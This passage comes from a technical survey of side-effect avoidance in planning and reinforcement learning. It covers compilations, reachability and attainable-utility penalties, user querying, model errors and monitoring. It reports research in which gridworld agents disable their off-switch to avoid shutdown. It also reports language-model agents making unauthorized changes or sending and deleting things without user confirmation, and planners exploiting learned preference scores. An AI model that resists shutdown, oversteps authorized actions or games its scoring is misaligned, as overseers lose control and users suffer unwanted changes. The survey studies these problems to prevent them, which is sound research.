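If the truck takes the direct route, the oil cuts the animals off from all three, which gives a goal score of 3. But the truck can also clean up to three cells after crossing them. In the paper's illustrated plan, it cleans cells to reopen routes to the tree and the fountain. Only the wood stays out of reach, so the goal score falls to 1. The plan's policy score is 2, because the raccoon also can't reach the fountain by its intended path.

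Both scores are attractive for underspecified goals because the truck's goal does not have to mention animals, although the list H must. H can in principle contain every possible goal of every agent, but a short list protects only the goals on it. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt other goals more in order to preserve the listed ones.

### Turning side effects into plan costs

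Many planners can minimize the total cost of a plan's actions. Klassen and colleagues therefore rewrite the original problem as a new one in which cost equals the number of side effects, a technique called *compilation*. The fluent-preserving compilation makes four changes:

1. A new fluent, *ended*, is false at first. Every original action gets the extra precondition that *ended* is false, and costs nothing.
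2. A new action, *end*, has the original goal as its precondition and makes *ended* true. After it, none of the original actions is possible.
3. Each fluent outside the goal gets two checking actions, which are possible only after *end*. The free one requires the fluent to have its initial value. The other costs 1 and requires the fluent to have changed. Either one marks the fluent as noted.
4. The new goal is that *ended* is true and every fluent outside the original goal has been noted.

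No action can change the original fluents after *end*, so exactly one of the two checks is possible for each fluent, and the planner cannot avoid the cost of a change. For the yard route, the compiled plan consists of the four original actions, *end*, and five checks. The checks for the open gate and the muddy rug cost 1 each and the other three cost 0, so the total is 2. The total for the hall route, calculated the same way, is 3. Since the original actions cost 0, a route with a hundred more steps that kept the rug clean would have a lower total than the yard route.

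*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, a separate report by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, proves that this works. Every compiled plan contains an original plan whose score is at most the compiled plan's cost, and every original plan extends to a compiled plan whose cost is at most the original plan's score. The lowest-cost compiled plans therefore contain exactly the fluent-preserving plans. Five checks can be ordered in 120 equally good ways, and a planner can waste time on them, so the implementation fixes the order in advance.

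This method uses the initial state, the goal, and each action's preconditions, add list and delete list. A fluent that appears on no action's lists always passes the free check.

### Checking what others can still do

To count blocked goals, the planner has to work out whether the beaver could still reach the tree, which is itself a planning problem. The goal-preserving compilation combines all these problems into one long plan. Once the truck has reached the factory, an action called *clone* copies the value of every fluent and ends the truck's turn. A *reset* action then restores the copied state and lets one of the animals act. If the animal reaches its goal, a check with no penalty becomes available. Otherwise the plan must include a check with a penalty equal to the weight of that goal. Another *reset* undoes the animal's actions, and the plan moves on to the next goal.

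The animals' moves in this plan are hypothetical. The plan includes them because an optimal plan contains a way to the fountain whenever one exists, and the truck's moves at the start of the plan determine whether one exists. This method needs the list H and the preconditions and effects of every agent's actions. A model learned only from recordings of trucks would not describe how beavers move.

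For policy side effects, someone supplies a plan for each of the other agents' goals. The compilation works backwards from the goal, computing which fluents must be true for the last action of the plan to succeed, then the last two, and so on. Kumar and colleagues use the same backward step to find necessary atoms, except that this version also rules out actions that delete something still needed. If the truck's final state satisfies any of these conditions, the other agent's policy still works and the check carries no penalty. The planner therefore doesn't have to search for the animals' routes, but it depends on an accurate description of every action in their plans.

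### The experiments of 2022

Klassen and colleagues ran the three methods on the wildlife domain and on three adapted benchmarks from the International Planning Competition: *zenotravel*, in which aircraft transport people, *floortile*, in which robots paint floor tiles, and *storage*, in which hoists move crates. They treated the aircraft, robots and hoists as separate agents, and chose these domains because agents in them can get in each other's way. They used the planner LM-Cut for all but the goal-preserving problems. Those problems involve copying and restoring states, which requires effects of the form "if this fluent is true, make its copy true", so the researchers solved them with the planner LAMA, which they let run to completion.

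In the table, the first number in each cell is for standard planning, which ignores side effects, and the second is for fluent-preserving planning. The third number, where there is one, is for the method that minimizes the side effects in that column.

| Problem | Fluent side effects | Policy side effects | Goal side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17, 13 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| zenotravel-a | 7, 5 | 4, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
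| zenotravel-b | 5, 5 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| zenotravel-c | 5, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| floortile-a | 6, 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| floortile-b | 5, 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| floortile-c | 5, 1 | 8, 5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| storage-a | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| storage-b | 8, 5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| storage-c | 14, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |

Some of these improvements follow from the definitions, since a fluent-preserving plan can't have more fluent side effects than a standard plan in any domain. The definitions don't guarantee that minimizing one kind of side effect reduces another, and the results there are mixed. In the wildlife problem, fluent-preserving planning cut the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three animal goals. In floortile-a, it cut the changes from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left reachable. A robot cannot stand on a painted tile, so where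 the first robot stops may matter more to the others than how many fluents it has changed. In storage-c, fluent-preserving planning reduced the changes and also made both blocked goals reachable.

Across the ten problems, fluent-preserving planning reduced the total number of fluent side effects from 77 to 50, but policy side effects only from 40 to 33. Policy-preserving planning reduced policy side effects to 11. These results support the argument that counting changes is a poor substitute for considering what other agents need. The evidence is thin, as Klassen and colleagues acknowledge, because the results depend heavily on the details of each domain. Standard planning blocked any goals in only three of the ten problems.

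Avoiding side effects also took much longer. The standard planner took about half a second per problem. Fluent-preserving planning took between 6 and 20 seconds, and goal-preserving planning took between 14 and 97 seconds.

Two further problems tested how a larger vocabulary affects computing time. Both are copies of storage-c with irrelevant objects added. The first has one duplicate of every object except the agents, and the second has two. The numbers of side effects did not change, but the time to compile the fluent-preserving problem rose from 0.9 seconds to 10.2 with one duplicate and 49.8 with two. The time to solve it rose from 7 seconds to 44 and 163.5. Standard planning took 0.4 seconds in all three cases.

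The slowdown occurs partly because the program writes out a separate concrete action for every combination of objects before compiling. With three times as many objects, an action with three parameters has 27 times as many concrete versions. The checks on individual fluents seem to contribute less, because the policy-preserving method has no such checks and slowed down almost as much. Klassen and colleagues suggest compiling the lifted descriptions directly, which might avoid much of this work. Still, a learned model that describes everything in the house would include many objects irrelevant to any one delivery, and these experiments suggest that those objects would slow side-effect methods far more than ordinary planning.

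Further limits, according to the paper, are that the two-phase setting leaves out agents that act at the same time and that the scores account for only the next goal after the plan, not a sequence of later ones.

### Trading changes against plan length

Giving actions zero cost is questionable if the robot's time or fuel matters. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) therefore minimize the sum of the ordinary action costs and a weight ω for every fluent whose final value differs from its initial one. They call the number of such fluents *plan disruption*. It includes the changes that the goal requires, but every successful plan must make those, so plans rank the same as they would if only fluent side effects were counted.

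Suppose there is a third delivery route, by the front path, with 12 actions and no side effects. The 2022 method always selects it. With a weight ω on each change, its total is 12 and the yard route's is 4 + 2ω, leaving out the change to "delivered" that both share, so the front path has the lower total only if ω is greater than 4. Someone therefore has to set ω by deciding how many extra actions are worth taking to keep the rug clean.

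Pozanco and colleagues offer two compilations. The *lazy* one checks every fluent after the goal is reached, much as in 2022, and gives exact results. It adds two actions per fluent plus two more, or 402 actions for 200 fluents. It penalizes changes only at the end, so the planner may have to backtrack many times.

The *eager* compilation adds no fluents or actions. It raises the cost of each original action by ω for every fluent on its add list that was initially false and every fluent on its delete list that was initially true. This gives the search information about disruption at every step, but it can overstate the total disruption. If a robot opens the gate and later closes it, the plan's cost still includes ω for the opening, even though the final state is unchanged. Both versions use the same add and delete lists as the fluent-preserving compilation, plus a cost for each action. The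 eager version seems better suited to large vocabularies.

### Penalties for lost options

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and rewards. The states need not be made up of fluents, so there may be none to count. Methods for MDPs instead measure how an action affects what the agent can do later, and subtract a penalty for that effect from the agent's reward.

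Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the largest expected value of γ<sup>N</sup> that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γ = 1, this is simply the probability of ever getting there. The penalty compares the current state s with a *baseline* state s′, which represents what would have happened otherwise:

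$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(s'; z) - R(s; z),\, 0\big).$$

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states z. In the delivery example, we leave "delivered" aside and assume that the robot could initially reach all 32 combinations of the other five fluents and can undo everything except a broken vase. With γ = 1, the yard route has a penalty of 0, because the robot can close the gate and clean the rug. The hall route has a penalty of 0.5, because it puts the 16 combinations with an intact vase out of reach. If the toppled shelf were permanent too, 24 combinations would be out of reach and the penalty would be 0.75, so a second permanent change adds less than the first.

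Earlier work had penalized only the loss of the starting state, so breaking a hundred vases drew the same penalty as breaking one. In one of the gridworlds that Krakovna and colleagues used, an agent has to push a box out of its way and can't return to the starting state whichever way it pushes. With the earlier penalty, the agent took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner for good, while with relative reachability it pushed the box to the side, where it could still move it.

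The choice of baseline proved just as important. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent also loses reachability through changes it didn't cause. In a gridworld with a sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Another baseline is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing since the start. With this baseline, an agent that earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt then put the vase back, because it would have broken by default. The *stepwise* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing for that one step.

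To compute this, the agent needs to know which states lead to which. In these experiments, it started by assuming no state was reachable from any other and added connections as it experienced transitions. It used a perfect model of the environment to predict the outcomes of doing nothing. The method also compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical for anything larger than gridworlds.

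#### Attainable utility preservation

Reachability treats every state as equally worth reaching. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions R<sub>1</sub>, ..., R<sub>n</sub>. For each one, the *Q-value* Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the discounted total of that reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. The penalty adds up the differences from doing nothing, written ∅:

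$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

The agent's reward is then R(s, a) − λ · Penalty / Scale, where the scale can be the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each later step in which the vase is intact, and the discount factor is 0.9. Doing nothing has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and breaking the vase has a Q-value of 0. The penalty and the scale are both 10, so breaking the vase lowers the agent's reward by λ.

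In the vase example, someone chose an auxiliary reward that depends on the vase, but in the experiments the auxiliary rewards were random. As few as five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box gridworld. Turner and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between goals, since an agent that wedges a box into a corner becomes worse at many things at once, probably including what its designers wanted. Their evidence comes from tiny environments in which the random rewards covered every state. In a house, a random reward might well not depend on anything people care about.

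Because the formula uses an absolute value, it penalizes the agent for becoming more capable as well as less capable. This is meant to keep the agent correctable. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any reward for longer, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The full method achieved the best outcome in each of five gridworlds. Agents using relative reachability, or a version of the method that penalized only losses, disabled the switch.

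The full method needs a model that can simulate several steps ahead, which is more than the formula suggests. An agent can learn the Q-values from experience without a model, but the version that did so also failed with the off-switch. Shutdown was two steps away, so the agent could wait one step and still disable the switch, and the penalty for disabling it immediately was therefore small. With a discount factor of 0.996 and a reward of 1 for each step the agent stayed on, the penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250. The fix was to simulate several further steps of doing nothing after each option and compare the results. Turner and colleagues gave perfect models to the agents that did this.

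#### Rewards for possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter: people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. The agent receives an extra reward for being able to complete a possible next task, such as putting flowers in the vase. Each task i consists of reaching one particular state, and F(i) is its probability. If actions have certain outcomes, the extra reward at the end of the current task is

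$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)},$$

where n<sub>i</sub> is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's current state, n′<sub>i</sub> is the number it would take from the baseline state, and β sets the importance of future tasks. If a task has become impossible from either state, its term is zero. The baseline thus works as a filter. Once the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, tasks that involve the sushi earn nothing, and the agent has no reason to take it.

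This paper rejects the stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues had introduced and a later version of the relative-reachability paper had adopted. In its counterexample, an agent must open a door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it later. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. A baseline that runs from the beginning still includes an intact vase, so it rewards closing the door. But agents had put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt under this same baseline, so neither baseline is safe in every case.

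In tests with boxes, vases and coins, rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start prevented side effects only when the task required no irreversible actions. The future-task reward with a baseline eliminated side effects in every environment where Krakovna and colleagues could compute it exactly. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest environment, where a neural-network approximation averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three when there was no extra reward.

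The agents learned the values of future tasks from their own transitions. They also learned from experience what happens when they do nothing. In states where they had not yet tried doing nothing, they assumed that the state would stay the same. This is a frame assumption for inaction, and it would be wrong when, for example, a vase is about to fall. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* adapts the idea of future tasks to classical planning and extends it to other agents. *Be Considerate* (2021) also considers other agents, but in reinforcement learning.

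More recent work modifies these penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but averages only the negative changes across several Q-value functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from arbitrary evaluators, such as smaller language models, so that the penalty can be used for language-model agents.

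### Asking people which changes are acceptable

An agent can also ask a person which changes matter, rather than guess as in all the methods so far. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of an environment into *free* ones, which the agent may change, *locked* ones, which it must not change, and *unknown* ones. Until told otherwise, the agent treats unknown features as locked. It looks for the best policy that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. This is stricter than comparing the first state with the last, since opening a door counts as a change even if the agent closes it again. The paper suggests a separate category for features that the agent may change temporarily.

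Asking about every feature would tire the user, so the algorithm first works out which ones are relevant. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve moving one of two boxes and opening a door, or only opening the door and taking a longer way round. The robot never benefits from touching a third box or another door, whatever the user says about the other features, so it need not ask about them. To find the relevant features, the algorithm plans as if the robot were allowed to change every unknown feature, notes which ones the best policy changes, forbids changes to some of those, and plans again. The four relevant features give 16 combinations to consider, and a pruning rule eliminates 11 of them.

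If the agent can ask about only k features, it chooses the set q with the smallest maximum *regret*:

$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\, c}\; \big(u(q', c) - u(q, c)\big).$$

Here c is the set of features that the user would in fact allow the agent to change, and u(q, c) is the value of the best safe policy once the user has answered the questions in q. The formula measures how much worse q could be than another set q′ of k questions, in the case least favourable to q. Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 trials on grids with ten randomly placed carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search over the relevant features, in less time.

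The agent needs the complete MDP, including the features that make up each state, which the paper assumes it has. The user only answers questions. The answers can correct an underspecified goal, but the agent can ask only about features in its model, and the algorithm selects only those that some predicted best policy would change. A sequel by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases in which the agent starts without knowing a safe policy and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. For agents that are unaware of their side effects, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) proposes learning about them from user feedback or having people rearrange the environment.

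*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) applies a similar division to the software tools that language-model agents call. It labels each tool according to whether the tool only computes something, reads data, changes data in a way that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. A program replays the agent's calls and checks, among other things, that the user confirmed every irreversible one beforehand. On one set of test tasks, a small language model without the paper's training deleted or sent something 94 times without confirmation.

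The checker uses these labels and a declaration of the resources each tool reads and writes, such as a particular calendar event. People write both by hand. Kovalenko and Redchych do not search for the plan with the fewest changes. Their labels indicate how serious a tool's effects can be, but do not list the effects of a particular call, such as what an email will do to the people who receive it.

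## How gaps in the model mislead these methods

These methods score plans by their predicted results, so an error in the action model can change which plan the planner picks. The model may lack a fluent such as "vase broken", or it may include the fluent but omit it from the effects of an action that changes it. It may list a precondition the action doesn't need or omit one it does. It may also contain a *spurious effect*, one that the action never has in the world.

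### What each error does to the scores

The table gives the usual consequences for two of the scores: the number of changed fluents and the number of goals other agents can no longer reach.

| Error in the model | Count of changed fluents | Count of blocked goals |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fluent | omits the change | omits goals about that fluent, and obstacles it would represent |
| Missing effect | too low | too low, if the effect is an obstacle |
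| Extra precondition | correct for each plan, but the planner may lose the least harmful plan | may ignore a goal that an agent can really reach |
| Missing precondition | wrong if the plan fails partway | too low, because agents appear able to do more than they can |
| Spurious effect | too high | too high, if the effect is an obstacle |

There are exceptions, because an effect can also undo damage. If the robot closes the gate on its way back and the model omits this, the count includes the gate as a side effect even though it is closed. If the robot leaves the gate open but the model has a spurious effect that closes it, the count misses a real side effect.

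A wrong precondition can make one score wrong without affecting the other. Suppose a model of the wildlife domain predicts every patch of oil correctly, but the animals' movement actions lack the precondition that a cell must be free of oil. The count of changed fluents still includes the oil, but the goal score drops to 0 because the beaver can walk through the oil in the model.

An extra precondition can remove a goal from consideration before planning starts. Klassen and colleagues count a goal as blocked only if the agent could reach it in the initial state, so their method needs a preprocessing step to filter out other goals. If the model wrongly requires beavers to swim everywhere, the tree appears out of reach, the filter drops that goal, and the truck can cut off the tree without penalty. Skipping the filter wouldn't help, because the goal would then add the same penalty to every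 plan and not affect the choice.

### The wrong route, chosen for safety

In a complete model of the house, the hall route has 3 side effects (a broken vase, a toppled shelf and a blocked doorway) and the yard route has 2, so a planner that minimizes side effects takes the yard. If the model omits the hall's 3 side effects, the same planner counts 0 for the hall and 2 for the yard, and takes the hall. A planner that ignored side effects and looked for the shortest plan would have taken the yard, which needs 4 actions instead of 6, and so would have caused 2 side effects instead of 3.

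Giving side effects more weight makes this worse. Pozanco and colleagues' version adds a weight ω to the ordinary action costs for each change, so the hall has a total cost of 6 and the yard 4 + 2ω. The planner chooses the yard when ω is below 1 and the hall when ω is above 1.

The model can mislead the planner without omitting all three of the crossing's effects. If it omits one, the routes tie at 2, and if it omits two, the planner chooses the hall. The choice goes wrong because the omissions are uneven. A model that omitted all five side effects would give both routes a score of 0, and Pozanco and colleagues' planner would then take the shorter route, through the yard. So a model that includes some of the side effects can lead to a worse choice than one that includes none.

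In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant comparison, such as which plans are feasible or which of them ranks as safest. By this standard, omitting one effect of the crossing is nearly harmless but omitting two is serious, although the model that omits two is only slightly less accurate.

In the wildlife example, the truck's direct route blocks 3 of the animals' goals on the complete model, and the route with cleaning blocks 1. If we delete the oil from the effects of the truck's movements, both routes appear to block 0 goals, so the method no longer favours cleaning. With the direct route, it still blocks 3 goals, the same number as standard planning in the 2022 experiments. The omission affects all the truck's routes alike, so it removes the benefit of the method without pushing the planner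 towards a particular bad plan.

### Why searching makes the gaps worse

With only two routes, random omissions don't often reverse the ranking. If the model omits each of the five side effects independently with probability 0.3, the hall appears to have fewer side effects than the yard about 12% of the time, and the two tie about 30% of the time. But planners compare many plans, and the plan with the lowest score is disproportionately likely to have side effects that the model omits.

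Take ten plans with two true side effects each, and again let the model omit every effect independently with probability 0.3. A given plan appears to have no side effects if the model omits both, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09. The probability that at least one of the ten appears harmless is therefore

$$1 - 0.91^{10} \approx 0.61.$$

With a hundred plans, it is more than 99.9%. The average plan appears to have 1.4 side effects, which is 0.6 too few. The best-looking of the ten appears to have about 0.4 on average, which is 1.6 too few. The model is the same in both cases, so the additional error comes entirely from picking the plan that appears to have the fewest side effects.

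All ten plans are equally damaging, so choosing one over another does no extra harm, though the predicted score will mislead anyone who relies on it. The choice can do harm when a better plan exists. Suppose there is an eleventh plan with only one true side effect. The model includes that effect with probability 0.7, and at least one of the other ten plans appears harmless with probability 0.61, so the planner prefers a more damaging plan at least 43% of the time.

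Treating the errors in different plans as independent is a simplification, because plans that share an action also share the model's omissions about it. Ten routes through the hall therefore share the same error, which makes them all look better by the same amount, and the planner ranks them above routes whose effects the model describes properly.

This selection effect is known as the *optimizer's curse*. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, explains, citing Smith and Winkler (2006), that even a model that is unbiased for every candidate overestimates the one a planner selects for its high predicted value. The problem is worse for a model with missing effects, because it already tends to overestimate candidates before the planner selects one.

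In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in planners that look for actions whose predicted final image resembles a picture of the goal. They tested whether distance to the goal could separate successful plans from failed ones on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Distance calculated from the real final image scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but distance calculated from the model's prediction scored only 0.54. The failure therefore came from the model's predictions, not the distance measure. Averaging 30 recorded demonstrations and executing the result, without a model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

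The effect depends on how large the model's errors are. In PushT, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block, Jia and colleagues found the opposite problem. In 29 of one planner's 34 failures, the model correctly ranked a known solution higher, but the search had never tried it, so more search is a sensible remedy. When they reduced the numerical precision of the PushT models, the failures became like those in Metaworld.

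More search can also widen the gap between predicted and real results. As a planner in *CriticJEPA* (2026) improved its actions over as many as 90 steps, its predicted error kept falling, but that gap nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The results in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) are more reassuring. Its planners all overestimated their results by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 for the shortest planning horizon, and the paper found no evidence that its gradient-based method exploited the model more than random sampling did. But all of these planners search for high predicted returns, so comparing them doesn't show how much searching itself adds to the overestimate.

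None of these experiments measured side effects, but they suggest that a model's average error rate is an unreliable guide to its errors on the plans a planner ranks highest. The same reasoning applies to side effects that the model omits.

### Errors that no failed plan reveals

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the robot's failures exposed the errors. In one case, the model predicted an open door, but the door stayed half open. Errors about goals tend to show up this way. If a model wrongly predicts that a plan will deliver a parcel, the parcel doesn't arrive, and somebody has a reason to check the model.

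When the robot breaks the vase in the hall, the parcel still arrives. A program that checks only the goal records a success, and the planner sends the robot through the hall again the next day. The blocked doorway might stop the robot during a later task, but by then little may connect the blockage with the first delivery.

Two of the other errors can prevent their own discovery. If the model contains a spurious effect, the planner avoids the action and never records the transition that would refute the effect. An extra precondition also keeps the robot from trying the action. A missing precondition is easier to discover, at least in the robot's own actions, because the robot tries the action and it fails.

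Tests of language-model agents provide some evidence of how often agents that complete a task also make unwanted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets to eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than today's leading models. For every task, the benchmark specifies the goal and the changes the user has authorized. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket.

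Of the runs that satisfied the goal, 12.8% also made unauthorized changes. This figure includes ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark sets no goal that a run could fail. On these requests, it counts any change as a violation unless the agent first asks what the user meant. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure is 4.1%, which better estimates how often a run approved by checking only the goal would contain unwanted changes. A model's success rate is also a poor guide to how often it makes unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 satisfied the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and 7.5%, respectively.

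The benchmark doesn't show that these agents mispredicted anything. An agent may have known it was adding a comment and thought the comment helpful. In planning, too, someone has to specify and check the permitted changes separately, because reaching the goal doesn't show which changes were permitted.

### Side effects from incomplete knowledge

Klassen and colleagues' 2022 work mostly assumes an accurate model and an underspecified goal. Saisubramanian and colleagues, who start from the model, attribute negative side effects to actions that affect aspects of the environment the model and objective leave out. This can happen even when the objective matches what the user wants. In Boston, self-driving cars instructed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and wouldn't move. The instruction was fine, but the cars' model didn't include the fact that edging forward would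 startle the birds into leaving, which in planning terms is a missing effect. The developers later added that effect.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may not know about its side effects in advance. First, side effects are inherently hard to identify. Second, people may use the agent in a different place from where its designers tested it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor in South Korea, a problem that emerged only after the product had reached Asia. Third, what counts as damage depends on users' preferences, which differ between individuals and cultures. A richer action model could help with the first two, but the third would remain even if the model were perfect.

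Their classification of side effects is also relevant to error signals. Side effects that prevent the agent from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify, while those that leave the task unaffected are typically hard to identify at design time. An agent may also observe a side effect without recognizing it as one. For example, a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that anyone objects to the scratch.

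*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines negative side effects as undesired and *unmodeled* effects. A count of the changes a model predicts can't include these effects.

### Four ways to catch the gaps

If the model may omit some of the damage, the missing information has to come from observation or from people. The table shows which errors four common proposals can catch, and when.

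| Proposal | Missing fluent | Missing effect | Wrong precondition | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring execution | no | after the action, if sensors report the fluent | if one is missing, when the action fails | only if the planner uses the action anyway |
| A person picks a plan | before execution, if the person knows | before execution, if the person knows | only if the person spots the mistake | before execution, if the person knows |
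| Learning from feedback | unreliably | after enough feedback | no | no |
| Adding a condition to the goal | only indirectly | only indirectly | no | no |

#### Monitoring execution

Robots have compared their plans with reality since the early 1970s, mainly to check whether a plan will still reach its goal. Klassen and colleagues suggest that monitors should also track which side effects have occurred or might occur. The system *OPINE-World* (2026) uses monitoring to repair its model, a learned program with which it plays puzzle games. When a prediction fails, it abandons the plan, briefly collects similar failures, and uses them to correct the program.

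Such a monitor can detect a missing effect only if its vocabulary includes the relevant fluent and a sensor reports it. Even then, the warning comes after the first damage, so whether it is soon enough depends on how the damage accumulates. The truck contaminates one cell at a time, so a monitor could detect the first unpredicted patch of oil and trigger replanning before the truck cuts off the fountain. The hall crossing breaks the vase, topples the shelf and blocks the doorway in a single step, so the monitor can only report the damage afterwards.

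*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes another way an agent can discover an error too late. A *reduced model* leaves out some possible outcomes to make planning faster, and the agent plans again if one of them occurs. In the paper's example, a robot on a pavement has a 10% chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. If the model ignores sliding, the robot discovers the error only when it is already in traffic, and has to replan there.

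The proposed remedy is to use the full model in states from which the agent is likely to reach a dangerous one, and the simple model elsewhere. Using the full model only in the dangerous states would not help, because the agent would already be there. In three test domains, this greatly reduced replanning in unsafe states with little effect on running time. The remedy requires a full model and a person who can list the dangerous features, and both may be missing when the model is learned.

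A monitor also needs a rule for what counts as a mismatch. Kumar and colleagues' operators treat a fact missing from the prediction as unknown, so a broken vase does not contradict the prediction. A monitor that treated every unpredicted change as an error would raise an alarm whenever the robot drove up to a pile of books.

In software, it is easier to compare complete states. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database in each of 507 business tasks with a reference version, which exposes duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. Somebody must prepare the reference for each task, so the method suits testing better than everyday use. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that a checklist written before a task can't cover all the ways the task might go wrong, such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart, and recommends a separate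 check of the recorded run for such extras. Both checks happen after the agent has acted, which may be soon enough to remove an item from a cart but not to recall an email.

#### Letting a person choose the plan

A planner can also produce several different plans and ask the user to pick one. Nguyen and colleagues proposed this in 2012 for users whose preferences the planner doesn't fully know. Klassen and colleagues note that a user who knows about effects the model omits may also avoid side effects that the model "does not predict and can not represent". Of the four proposals, only this one can directly deal with a missing fluent before a side effect occurs. A user who reads "cross the hall" may remember the vase, even if they didn't think of it when they stated the goal.

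The person has to know about the danger, though, and the plans have to show it. A list of concrete movements might remind the user of the vase, but a summary that reads "hall: 0 side effects, yard: 2" would make the wrong route look better. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) argues that agents sometimes need to tell users about potential side effects beforehand so that users can step in, for example if a program that books flights is about to sign them up for a credit card. But an agent can only warn of effects it predicts. The user can also choose only from the plans offered, and if an extra precondition has ruled out the yard, these may be three versions of the hall route. Klassen and colleagues add that picking a plan may take more human effort than is available. A user would soon tire of choosing plans for a robot that makes forty deliveries a day.

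#### Learning from feedback

Feedback can make up for an effect missing from the agent's model, even if no one describes that effect. In the 2022 paper by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, the agent learns a penalty for taking a given action in a given state. It then looks for a policy with a low total penalty whose performance on the original task stays within a set margin of the best possible. If pushing a box over a rug dirties the rug, the agent needs to learn only that people object to pushing the box there.

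One study compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated domains, one with a box and a rug and the other with a car and puddles. Corrections needed the fewest examples, but they require a person to watch the agent constantly, stop it at an unacceptable action and name a better one. Having a person approve or reject randomly chosen actions also greatly reduced side effects after 500 questions. Human demonstrations were less reliable because they contain no information about situations the person never entered. The more recent *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an agent that chooses the type of feedback it expects to be most informative.

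A missing fluent undermines all of these methods. When Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein removed the type of floor surface from the agent's state, the agent became worse at avoiding side effects. Pushing the box over a rug and pushing it over bare floor were now the same action in the same state in its model, so the agent could not distinguish the pushes that people penalized from those they did not.

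The same paper proposes that people rearrange the environment around such agents, which requires no change to the model. The agent shows a person a few examples of what it intends to do. If the person sees a problem, they pick the modification, such as rolling up the rug, that best balances the reduction in damage against the effort. They undo the change if it prevents the agent from completing its task. Moving the vase out of the hall, for example, would protect it even from a robot whose model doesn't include vases.

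The selection effect also applies to learned penalties. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested robot planners that search for actions with a high score from a model of human preferences. They ran the search in the true simulator, so every prediction about the world was correct and only the scores could be wrong. Searching harder reduced the true return by up to 76%, even though the scoring models correctly predicted 75–97% of held-out preference labels, some of which came from people and others from a program. In one task with human labels, the robot never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while a policy that imitated demonstrations opened it in all 10 of its runs.

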